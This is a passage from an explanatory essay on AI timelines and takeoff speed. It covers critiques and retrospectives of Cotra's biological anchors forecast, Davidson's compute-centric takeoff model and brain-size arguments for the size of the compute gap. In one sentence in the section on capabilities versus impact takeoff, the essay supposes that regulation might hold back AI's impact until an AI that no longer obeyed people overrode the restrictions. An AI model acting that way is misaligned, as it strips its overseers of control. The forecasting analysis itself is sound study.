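Yudkowsky also expected new methods to overturn the estimate. He pointed out that, at the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, AI methods would have become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. The methods of 2006 should therefore have been able to match any 2021 system by using 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers, and extra computing power didn't help much.

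Yudkowsky suspected that loosely constrained numbers, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had let Cotra arrive at a date that sounded reasonable. Her median was 30 years away, which fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, though Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions that he had, not entirely seriously, offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

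### An upper bound, if the method works

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would stick to the methods of 2020. By the estimated date, somebody might have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper bound. Cotra had written that her model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the very near term and understated it for dates like 2075. In the near term, a lack of data or testing could hold developers back.

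Karnofsky also thought Platt's law was a poor criticism. If advanced AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, people who said "a few decades" were doing well, and a 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 was impressive. The forecasts don't follow the law very closely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, so his two forecasts were 22 and 41 years ahead.

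But a compute-heavy route gives an upper bound only if it leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT was a strong contender for producing transformative AI. Jennifer Lin raised a related problem in a prize-winning review of Cotra's report. Even if developers could use as much computation as evolution did to search for a mind, they would have to specify a set of designs that includes a successful one and can be searched efficiently. If they don't know how to do that, even the evolution anchor may not be an upper bound.

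### Changing the trends and keeping the biology

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the anchors distracted from the assumption that drove the whole result, which was that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, including 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

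A 2022 forecasting tournament incidentally tested how much the trends mattered. Its participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who forecast hardware prices, spending on the largest AI training run and algorithmic efficiency. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. The result was a 35 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2070 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. Cotra's own inputs gave about 46 percent by 2050, so changing the trend inputs while keeping the same anchors moved the median by decades. The superforecasters' inputs weren't necessarily better. They were made two years after Cotra's, but by 2023 Epoch's data already contradicted some of them.

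In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and put the chance of it arriving at 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and found recent progress surprisingly fast. She had also become more hopeful about training on short tasks, which would favour the anchors that required less compute. Her main reasons did not include faster algorithmic progress, the input that later proved furthest off.

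### A threefold gain every year

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecast with events in February 2026. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had used Epoch's data to check Davidson's later version of the model. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected a factor of 3.6. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close, but they didn't account for longer training runs. Their big mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200 percent, or a factor of three.

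Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the earliest of them. The 2019 program needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months on average. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at an image test but can't yet measure progress on a transformative task. She warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model.

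Her adjustment accounted for the smaller part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, still far below three times. Alexander explains that later research found very different rates for different tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the frontier of AI had much more room for improvement.

About two years after Cotra's report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted faster algorithmic progress than the report assumed. He also criticised its model for using a single fixed rate of progress instead of a range of rates that could change over time. Cotra's wide range of anchors made her forecast look very uncertain, but the forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

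### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

A simple calculation shows why the rate matters so much. If developers need *D* more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and it grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

*D* / log₁₀ *g*.

Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Closing it takes 22 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises the 3.6 to about 8.3 and shortens the time to 13 years. Adding one OOM to the compute requirement delays the date by only a little less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster.

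The same formula gives the dates below for Cotra's main anchors, starting from GPT-3 (about 10²³ FLOP in 2020) and assuming that growth never slows.

| Anchor | OOMs beyond GPT-3 | Year reached at 3.6× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, seconds to minutes | 8 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Neural network, hours to days | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
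| Neural network, months to years | 15 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2052 | 2037 |

Suppose the anchor based on hours to days is correct. A forecaster who used the evolution anchor, which puts the requirement about three million times too high, would be off by six years at the faster rate. A forecaster who used the correct anchor and the slower rate would be off by ten years.

Cotra's forecast was slower than this calculation suggests. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate 12 orders of magnitude take 30 years. Growth of 10.7 times a year can't last indefinitely. Crox expected physical compute to grow more slowly as the cost of building data centres for the largest models approached hundreds of billions of dollars.

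The highest and lowest anchors in Cotra's forecast also roughly cancelled out. Alexander notes that keeping only the hours-to-days anchor hardly changes the result. He adds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and concludes that this rules out her shortest horizon. But Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, and a model trained on short tasks may be able to do much longer ones, so a finished model's abilities don't show which anchor was right.

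### The requirement still mattered

Epoch's figures explain only part of the shift in Davidson's estimate from 2043 to 2030. Alexander attributes the whole shift to them, but Crox had changed two things. Starting from a version of the model that gave 2040, Crox found that faster growth in effective compute brought full automation of the economy forward only to late 2034.

Crox also lowered the amount of compute required. Davidson had assumed 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Using Davidson's assumption about how much more compute it takes to go from automating a few tasks to automating all of them, he calculated a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing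 for slower growth and other scenarios.

The mistake of nearly four orders of magnitude in the requirement therefore mattered at least as much as the mistake in growth. But Crox corrected the requirement by looking at what existing AI could do, without a better estimate of the brain or of evolution. His figure of 2.5 percent is uncertain, and he considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. Still, researchers can keep checking such an estimate as AI improves, unlike an estimate of how many nematodes were alive 600 million years ago.

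### Who was right

Cotra was right that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, and that researchers could usefully measure improvements in algorithms as a multiple of compute. Models went well beyond the level at which Yudkowsky had expected scaling to stall, but his guess was about the exact GPT design, and developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning.

He was closer on the date. He had argued that AI would probably arrive before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones, and so far the first looks more likely. He had also written that even a modest change within deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would invalidate Cotra's estimate if it made the compute required halve more often than every two years. If efficiency triples each year, the compute required halves about every seven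 and a half months.

If transformative AI arrives around 2030, that will be weak evidence for the anchors. At the measured rate of growth, they span 2025 to 2037, so almost any date in that period would be close to one of them. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that such AI would arrive in the late 2020s, without counting the compute needed for training. Cotra counted it and got a date that now looks about twenty years too late. The earlier predictions may look better because the errors in their cruder method happened to cancel.

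The record since 2020 also bears on whether progress will be sudden. Alexander identifies only one bend in the trend during that period, in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, the leading score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. That is a large acceleration, but the score still rose steadily.

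Steady progress so far makes a later jump less likely without ruling it out. Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 50 percent chance to a jump somewhere in the next 12 OOMs, with every point equally likely. Developers have since crossed about six OOMs without one, so that person should now put the chance of a jump in the remaining six at one in three. Someone who expected the jump only once AI could match the best human researchers should change their estimate much less, because AI was well below that level for most of the six OOMs already crossed.

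## Takeoff as a distance divided by a speed

Takeoff could be fast even without a sudden jump, because steady progress can also be over quickly. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long takeoff would last if AI improved without any jumps. He kept Cotra's idea that enough compute can train AI to do any cognitive work, and added an estimate of what AI could do with less compute. His report was the first to replace the argument from apes with a detailed argument about how sudden takeoff would be.

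### Where the clock starts and stops

Davidson measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or does with their brain, so it includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means automating the task would be profitable, and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace the people doing the task.

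He admits that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as driverless vehicles, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so automating 20 percent of their tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

This definition covers what AI could do, but its use may lag far behind. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, therefore distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Regulation could spread the impact over decades even if capabilities rose within months. Regulation could also hold back nearly all of the impact until an AI that no longer obeyed people overrode the restrictions. Christiano's test measures impact, since it is based on how fast world output doubles.

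Davidson measures takeoff only up to the point where AI matches people. He guessed that AI would far surpass them less than a year later, mainly because so many AI workers could then do AI research. Later models of software progress cover this step in more detail.

### The simple calculation

Davidson calls the distance the effective FLOP gap. It is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20 percent of them. From weak evidence about machine learning and brain size, he guessed a factor of 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible. In his best-guess scenario, with the algorithms of 2020, the 20 percent level takes 10³² FLOP and full automation takes 10³⁶.

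The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

"Software" here means the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add up.

Davidson first estimated what these rates would be without any help from AI. He expected investment to rise steeply after a "wake-up", when AI could readily automate about 6 percent of tasks and investors and governments recognized its value.

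For software, past data suggested that efficiency had doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. If cumulative spending grew by 25 percent a year, efficiency would grow by about 31 percent a year and double every 2.2 years. Hardware research had produced larger gains, with FLOP per dollar doubling about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending. But cumulative hardware spending was already large and would take years to start growing quickly, so FLOP per dollar would at first double only about every three years.

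He also expected worldwide spending on AI chips to double every three years. The share of those chips used in the largest training run could triple each year until it reached a limit.

Together, these rates give about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, falling to 0.4 once the share of chips stops rising. If the rising share covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, the other 3 take 3/0.4, or about 8 years, so the average speed is roughly 0.5 OOMs a year. If the gap were only 2 OOMs, takeoff would last two to three years. Halving the distance cuts the time by about two thirds because the rising share of chips provides the same one-off gain.

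### AI speeds up its own development

The Full Takeoff Model, which programmers at Epoch AI built for Davidson, adds the work that AI itself would do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives its equations, which combine Cotra's framework with economic models of automation. The program repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Find the share of tasks that AI trained with that much compute can automate.
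3. Work out how much this speeds up software research, hardware research and the economy.
4. Update software, FLOP per dollar and spending, then start again.

Much depends on the third step, because the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, while AI at least keeps up on its own tasks, so output doubles. Developers can also run far more AIs than there were workers, but this adds only so much to output, because people still do half the tasks at a limited pace. Davidson guessed that even unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output only another fourfold. On that guess, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8.

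In general, if AI automates a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

The range is about 1.25 to 2 when AI automates 20 percent of tasks, and 4 to 64 when it automates 75 percent. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess about how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. If extra work couldn't make up for any of the shortage, the exponent would be 1 and the extra AIs would add nothing. In the formula, the last tasks to be automated matter most, so progress accelerates sharply towards the end of takeoff.

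At full automation the formula would give infinite output. Davidson prevented this by assuming that some tasks require physical equipment that no amount of thinking can replace. He made what he called a wild guess that unlimited AI workers without any new equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computing power available for experiments sets a similar limit.

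### From eight years to three

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, without AI's help | 8 years |
| Full model, without AI's help | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI's help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

Without AI's help, the full model gives a slower takeoff than the simple calculation because it includes further obstacles to research. AI's help shortens that takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

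For the last row, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times. He redrew any combination that implied the AI of the time could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding it up a good deal when takeoff began. Among simulations that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff lasted 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th.

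The simulations also show how fast things would be changing before full automation. These are median doubling times, in years:

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The model overstates how fast world output would grow, because it assumes that people put AI to work as soon as the AI can do a task. Davidson's own best guess was that, a couple of times during the transition, world output would double three or four times as fast as it had in the previous doubling. That is close to the border between slow and fast takeoff on Christiano's test.

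### Continuous progress can be fast

Davidson's most important result is that takeoff could take less than a year without a discontinuity. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report, he gave this a probability of about 15 percent. Allowing for discontinuities raised his probability of such a short takeoff to about 25 percent, so continuous progress accounted for more than half of that probability.

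In the fastest scenario in his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the gap is 1 OOM and the speed is 2 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts six months. Effective compute grows by about 1.3 percent a day throughout. It grew by about 1 OOM a year over the previous decade, according to the slides, so this takeoff would fit one year of progress at the old rate into half a year. AI Impacts' finding that jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare is therefore not evidence against a takeoff like this one.

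Such a short takeoff needs a small gap and a high speed. The gap might be small because companies usually have to reorganise their work before AI can take over part of a job. If they don't have time for that, AI that can usefully do 20 percent of the work may have to be nearly good enough to do all of it. The speed would come largely from developers putting a much bigger share of the world's chips into one training run.

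Davidson thought Christiano was probably right that progress would be continuous, but he didn't think continuous progress had to be slow. This weakens a common reply to the hominin analogy. Even if AI development has no equivalent of the sudden change in what evolution selected for, that isn't a reason to expect takeoff to take years. The length of takeoff depends on the size of the gap and how fast developers cross it.

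Davidson's model assumes that progress is continuous, so it can't be used as evidence that progress will be continuous. He separately estimated about a 6 percent chance of a jump worth more than ten years of progress around the human level. Within the model, the closest thing to a threshold effect is a very small gap.

A fast takeoff can also come late. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a smaller gap means AI able to do 20 percent of tasks arrives later and has less time to help with research. When Davidson narrowed the gap this way, takeoff became two years shorter, but full automation came three years later. Lowering the compute needed for full automation, however, makes takeoff earlier and faster. With a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median length of takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

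### What the model leaves out

Davidson assumed that developers would reach full automation by improving and enlarging the kind of AI that existed in 2020, so his model does not cover a new paradigm that made compute comparisons useless. He also left out data, training environments, and delays in putting AI to use or moving people to new work. Takeoff would be slower if data and training environments took a long time to produce, and possibly faster if developers could expand them quickly. When he adjusted informally for all this, he kept his median at 3 years but widened the range, with a 10 percent chance of a takeoff under about four months and a 10 percent chance of one over 20 years.

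One critic looked at how the model's code fills in the levels of automation that Davidson didn't estimate directly. In the best-guess scenario, AI that can automate 5 percent of tasks requires about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a user raises the compute needed for the hardest tasks a thousandfold but keeps the figure for 20 percent, the code lowers the figure for 5 percent to about 3 × 10²⁹. The wake-up then comes more than two years earlier, even though the user has no new evidence about the easy tasks.

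The critic concluded that results such as "a slower takeoff means earlier full automation" may reflect the model rather than the world. Whatever makes takeoff slow, such as difficulty fitting AI into existing work, might also make AI less useful in research. Davidson answered that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20 percent level, they are probably closer together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't answer the broader objection. The finding that continuous progress can be fast is more secure, because it depends only on a short distance and a high speed.

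Reviewers also disputed how much adding researchers speeds up research. Davidson's setting implies that doubling their number speeds it up by about 60 percent. One reviewer thought the true figure was far lower, and found that using about 7 percent instead would delay full automation from 2040 to 2045. Davidson conceded that his setting might be too generous, but replied that human research fields hire weaker people as they grow, while every copy of an AI is equally good. Developers could also run fewer copies at a higher speed, which would be most useful if adding copies did little to speed up research.

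The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* expected algorithms to matter more than the model allows. In the model, a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute at any scale. But in a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network, the transformers' advantage grew with compute. Extending that pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make the advantage about 150 times larger, and three such improvements would together amount to a factor of several million. This is a long extrapolation from one comparison, but it fits the later finding that algorithms at the frontier improved much faster than those for the simple image test Cotra had relied on.

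The same reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if a new trick, such as a better way to get a model to reason step by step, had rapidly taken AI to full automation within a few years. The training for long reasoning that began in 2024 was such a trick. Progress on Epoch's capability index sped up afterwards, but scores kept rising steadily, as they would in a takeoff model without jumps.

Epoch has since built a broader model called GATE. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged that it better represents how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories.

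### Inputs that events have overtaken

Davidson called his assumed rate of algorithmic progress conservative, and it proved much too slow. He had noted that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer and speed up takeoff.

He also expected the wake-up in about 2034, but the surge in investment began roughly a decade earlier. The earlier start brings the date of full automation forward without necessarily making takeoff faster. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run could still grow by 3 to 4 OOMs. The more of that growth developers use before AI reaches the 20 percent level, the less they have left for crossing the gap quickly.

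Letting a model think for longer has also become more important, and leading models now routinely do so. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He calculated that substituting thinking time for training could bring full automation about five years closer.

His estimate that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks is also out of date. He based it on AI's annual revenue, then under $100 billion. But revenue measures what customers already pay for, while his definition depends on what organisations could automate within a year if they tried. He acknowledged that there was no straightforward way to measure this. It is therefore hard to tell when AI reaches the 20 percent threshold, or to check his estimate of the gap until takeoff is well under way.

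## Brain-size comparisons in model parameters and scaling arguments

Davidson could not measure the effective FLOP gap, so he guessed its size from several kinds of evidence, two of which compare brain sizes. His model therefore assumes smooth progress but still uses the hominin analogy to help set this one parameter.

### What went into the 4 orders of magnitude

Davidson borrows Hans Moravec's image of cognitive tasks as a landscape and AI as a rising tide that has so far covered only the lowest ground. Each task's area is proportional to what people earned from it in 2020, and its height is the effective compute AI needs to do it. The gap is the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do a fifth of the tasks, weighted by those earnings, to AI that can do all of them.

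The compute gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them can't be larger than the gap between existing AI and full automation. Davidson put the training compute needed for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the limit was less than 12 orders of magnitude. He also doubted that a run 300 times larger would produce AI able to do 20 percent of tasks, which lowered the limit to 9.

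Much of the remaining evidence came from AI itself. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. After using both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size, or 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them. He got a similar figure from Lukas Finnveden's projections of how larger GPT models would do on various language tests. In those projections, models needed about 4 orders of magnitude more compute to score 90 percent on the last test than on the first. Davidson cut this to 3 because training methods had improved, then added 2 because jobs vary more than language tests do.

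Some kinds of AI also take far more computation to train than others. AlphaStar and the first GPT model had similar numbers of parameters, but training AlphaStar took about 10,000 times as much computation. Slow feedback could widen the gap too. If AI can learn the easiest fifth of tasks with feedback every ten seconds, but must wait a month for feedback on the hardest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

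The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5. These are the ones that suggest a size for the gap directly:

| Evidence | Suggested gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Wait for feedback in training | more than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animals | about 3 | 2 |
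| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |

Davidson's shorter summary combines the two brain rows into a single figure of about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). His overall guess is 4 OOMs, within a range of 1 to 8. A weighted average of the table is 4.2 OOMs, or 5 without the brain rows, so the brain comparisons lower the estimate by a little under one OOM.

Another reason for a small gap, which the average leaves out, is that it's hard to automate only part of a job. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, with every job made up of 90 of them. Suppose a company can't usefully hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. Then AI has little effect on any job until it can do nearly 90 of the 100 tasks, and soon afterwards it can do every job completely. Davidson gave this argument a weight of 4 but no figure.

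### From chimpanzees to training compute

A human brain has a little over three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons, as a chimpanzee brain. The nearest thing to a synapse in a neural network is a parameter, so the chimpanzee comparison equates this difference with a threefold increase in parameters. In 2022, while developing the language model Chinchilla, DeepMind found that developers get the most from a compute budget by increasing parameters and training data in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so tripling both takes about nine times as much compute, or about one order of magnitude more.

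If a chimpanzee bred for the purpose still couldn't do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, then AI at the 20 percent level falls somewhere between chimpanzee and human, and the gap is less than 1 OOM. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee to human, larger brain only | 3 times | 0.5 |
| The same, with data increased to match | 9 times | 1 |
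| The same, with a brain design three times as efficient | about 100 times | 2 |
| Rat to human | 30,000 to 1 million times | 4.5 to 6 |

Davidson wrote that humans "perhaps" gained a factor of three from better design. Nobody has measured this factor. If Yudkowsky was right that most of the difference between the species is algorithmic, three may be far too low.

Hominins' learning data did not increase in proportion to their brain size, since humans spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* concludes that a model three times as large, with three times the data, might gain more than hominins did, so the gap might be smaller still.

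One of Davidson's reviewers compared learning time across species, using the age at which young animals start to search for a hidden object. Cats do this at about two weeks, non-human great apes at five months and human infants at eight months. The reviewer saw a roughly constant ratio between these ages and the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The figures fit this only loosely, since a human has about 65 times as many cortical neurons as a cat but takes only about 17 times as long to start searching.

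The same figures in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raise a problem for the first step. On these numbers, humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes (16.3 billion versus 7.5 to 9 billion). If the cortex is the right part of the brain to count, the model has to grow only twofold, and the gap shrinks from 1 order of magnitude to 0.6.

The choice of animal matters even more. Davidson didn't think it was crazy that rats could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, though he found chimpanzees more plausible. The reviewer called such estimates very ungrounded because they are guesses about what work a chimpanzee or a mouse could do under the right conditions.

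### What a 10 percent larger brain is worth

A comparison among people avoids some of these problems, because all human brains have much the same design. After a few hours with the research on brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. His summaries round this to 5. If every further 10 percent adds the same amount, a brain *r* times as large adds

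5 × ln(*r*)/ln(1.1) ≈ 121 × log₁₀ *r* points.

Tripling brain size takes 11.5 of these steps and adds about 60 points. A tenfold increase takes 24 steps and adds about 120 points, or 110 with the unrounded figure.

Davidson thought that raising IQ by 110 points, from 45 to 155, would be enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times as large on ten times the data takes 100 times the compute, so the gap is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). But people with larger brains don't live through more experience. If the amount of data stays the same, training the larger model takes only ten times the compute, and the gap is 1 OOM. If going from 70 to 125 is enough, the gap halves to 0.5 OOMs.

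The figure of 4.5 points fits the correlation of about 0.3 between brain volume and IQ that Yudkowsky cited. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. If the standard deviation of brain volume is about 10 percent of the average, then a brain about 10 percent larger goes with an IQ 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points higher.

That relationship is weak, with brain volume accounting for about 9 percent of the variation in IQ. If one person's brain is 10 percent larger than another's, the person with the smaller brain will still have the higher IQ about 41 percent of the time. Comparisons between siblings nevertheless suggest that brain size has some causal influence on intelligence, although most of the genetic influence on intelligence doesn't work through it. Davidson's figure may be a little low, since larger human brains have less densely packed neurons. He calculated that 10 percent more neurons, rather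 than 10 percent more volume, might add 5.8 IQ points.

The extrapolation is much less secure. Davidson needs 24 steps, but very few people have brains even 30 percent larger than average, which is about three steps.

The formula gives absurd results when applied to other species. If neuron count replaces brain volume, a chimpanzee has an IQ of about 40, a pigeon has one of about minus 200, and an African elephant, with nearly three times as many neurons as a human, has one of 156. These results show that the formula can't be a general law connecting neurons and intelligence, though they don't refute the relationship among people, since IQ tests were never meant for animals. Davidson needs the formula to hold for neural networks, which differ from human brains more than a pigeon's brain does.

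### Intelligence on a single scale

Davidson's main caveat is that both comparisons treat intelligence as one-dimensional, so that a system with more of it is better at everything. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. He also suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but that the methods used to automate those tasks brought nobody close to automating the rest.

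AI has continued to develop unevenly, so its abilities don't match any single point on a scale from chimpanzee to human. In 2026, models were solving well-known open problems in mathematics, but agents were still worse than experienced people at carrying out a whole research project.

The reviewer used this unevenness to answer the argument from apes. If primate brains kept growing, they would overtake humans at nearly every task at about the same time, because all primates think in similar ways. AI works differently, so it should become useful in many fields before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer admitted that this isn't conclusive, because an AI might be so strong in some fields that its weaknesses elsewhere wouldn't matter.

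The reviewer thought that Davidson's brain figures could only be lower bounds, because tasks differ both in how much intelligence they demand of a person and in how hard they are for a machine compared with a person. Brain comparisons cover only the first difference, while AI has to overcome both. If several methods each give a lower bound, the right procedure is to take the highest one, which Davidson's blend doesn't do. On this view, the gap should be at least as wide as the AI evidence suggests, or about 5 orders of magnitude.

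IQ comparisons could still be informative if partial automation is as difficult as Davidson suspects. Automating the easy tasks would then have little effect until AI could also do the hard ones, so the unevenness of AI's abilities would matter less.

### Two orders of magnitude or four

In Davidson's simple calculation without AI's help, the rising share of chips covers the first OOM, so a gap of *G* OOMs takes about

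(*G* − 1)/0.4 years.

If the gap is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), as the brain comparisons suggest, takeoff would last two to three years. The AI evidence alone suggests a gap of 5 OOMs, which would take ten years. Blending the two gives a gap of 4 OOMs and a takeoff of about eight years, so including the brain comparisons shortens takeoff by about two years.

The effect is modest, and most of it comes from the IQ comparison. Removing only the animal row from the weighted average raises the gap by 0.2 OOMs, or about half a year of takeoff. Relying on chimpanzees alone would give a much more dramatic estimate. At the initial speed of 0.7 OOMs a year, developers would cross a gap of 1 OOM in about 17 months.

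The argument that there was a threshold between apes and humans is represented in this model by a very small gap. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Davidson's response to a version of the argument designed to withstand Christiano's objection. In this hypothetical version, evolution had been selecting for a useful ability all along, and humans still suddenly surpassed every other species. Davidson said that such a pattern would be two to three times as likely if some new technique could improve AI by several orders of magnitude within months. Someone who initially gave such a technique a 5 percent probability should therefore raise it to about 10 to 14 percent.

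Davidson considered this a small change, partly because the imagined experiment never happened in evolution. He also thought it was weaker evidence for a tiny gap than his other sources. Alexander found it odd to describe the possibility as a gap in compute, since somebody could discover a better kind of AI at any point, however large the largest training run was.

### A ladder of neurons

Animal brains can also support an argument for gradual progress. In a 2018 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Christiano suggested judging AI by what evolution achieved with each tenfold increase in computing power. He described a sequence from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and finally humans, with a roughly tenfold increase at each step. In this sequence humans are just the next step up, and AI should pass through recognizable levels before it reaches theirs.

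Neuron counts fit this description fairly well until the end:

| Animal | Neurons | OOMs above the previous animal |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | |
| Frog | 16 million | 1.2 |
| Pigeon | 310 million | 1.3 |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 0.9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 1.1 |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.5 |

The last step, from chimpanzees to humans, is only about half as long as the others, yet it separates a species that fishes for termites from one that builds spacecraft. The steps are more even if a macaque, with about 6 billion neurons, replaces the chimpanzee as the primate below humans. The last step is then a little over 1 OOM, with the chimpanzee halfway up it.

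Even a regular ladder wouldn't imply a slow takeoff. If developers increase data in proportion to model size, each tenfold increase in size takes a hundredfold increase in training compute. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year in effective compute, AI would climb a rung every two years and go from chimpanzee to human in about one year. Christiano's ladder therefore gives more warning than a threshold would, but the final stage could still be as short as someone relying on the hominin analogy would expect.

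The ladder also assumes that more neurons mean more ability, which researchers have found hard to test. For its *investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*, AI Impacts asked 83 people to judge anonymous descriptions of four animals' behaviour in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had twice as many. Participants rated the two animals with more neurons as more intelligent overall, mainly because those animals used tools, and didn't consistently favour birds or primates. The result supports comparing neuron counts across quite different kinds of brain, but it covers only one doubling, and four animals are too few to show that the neurons caused the difference.

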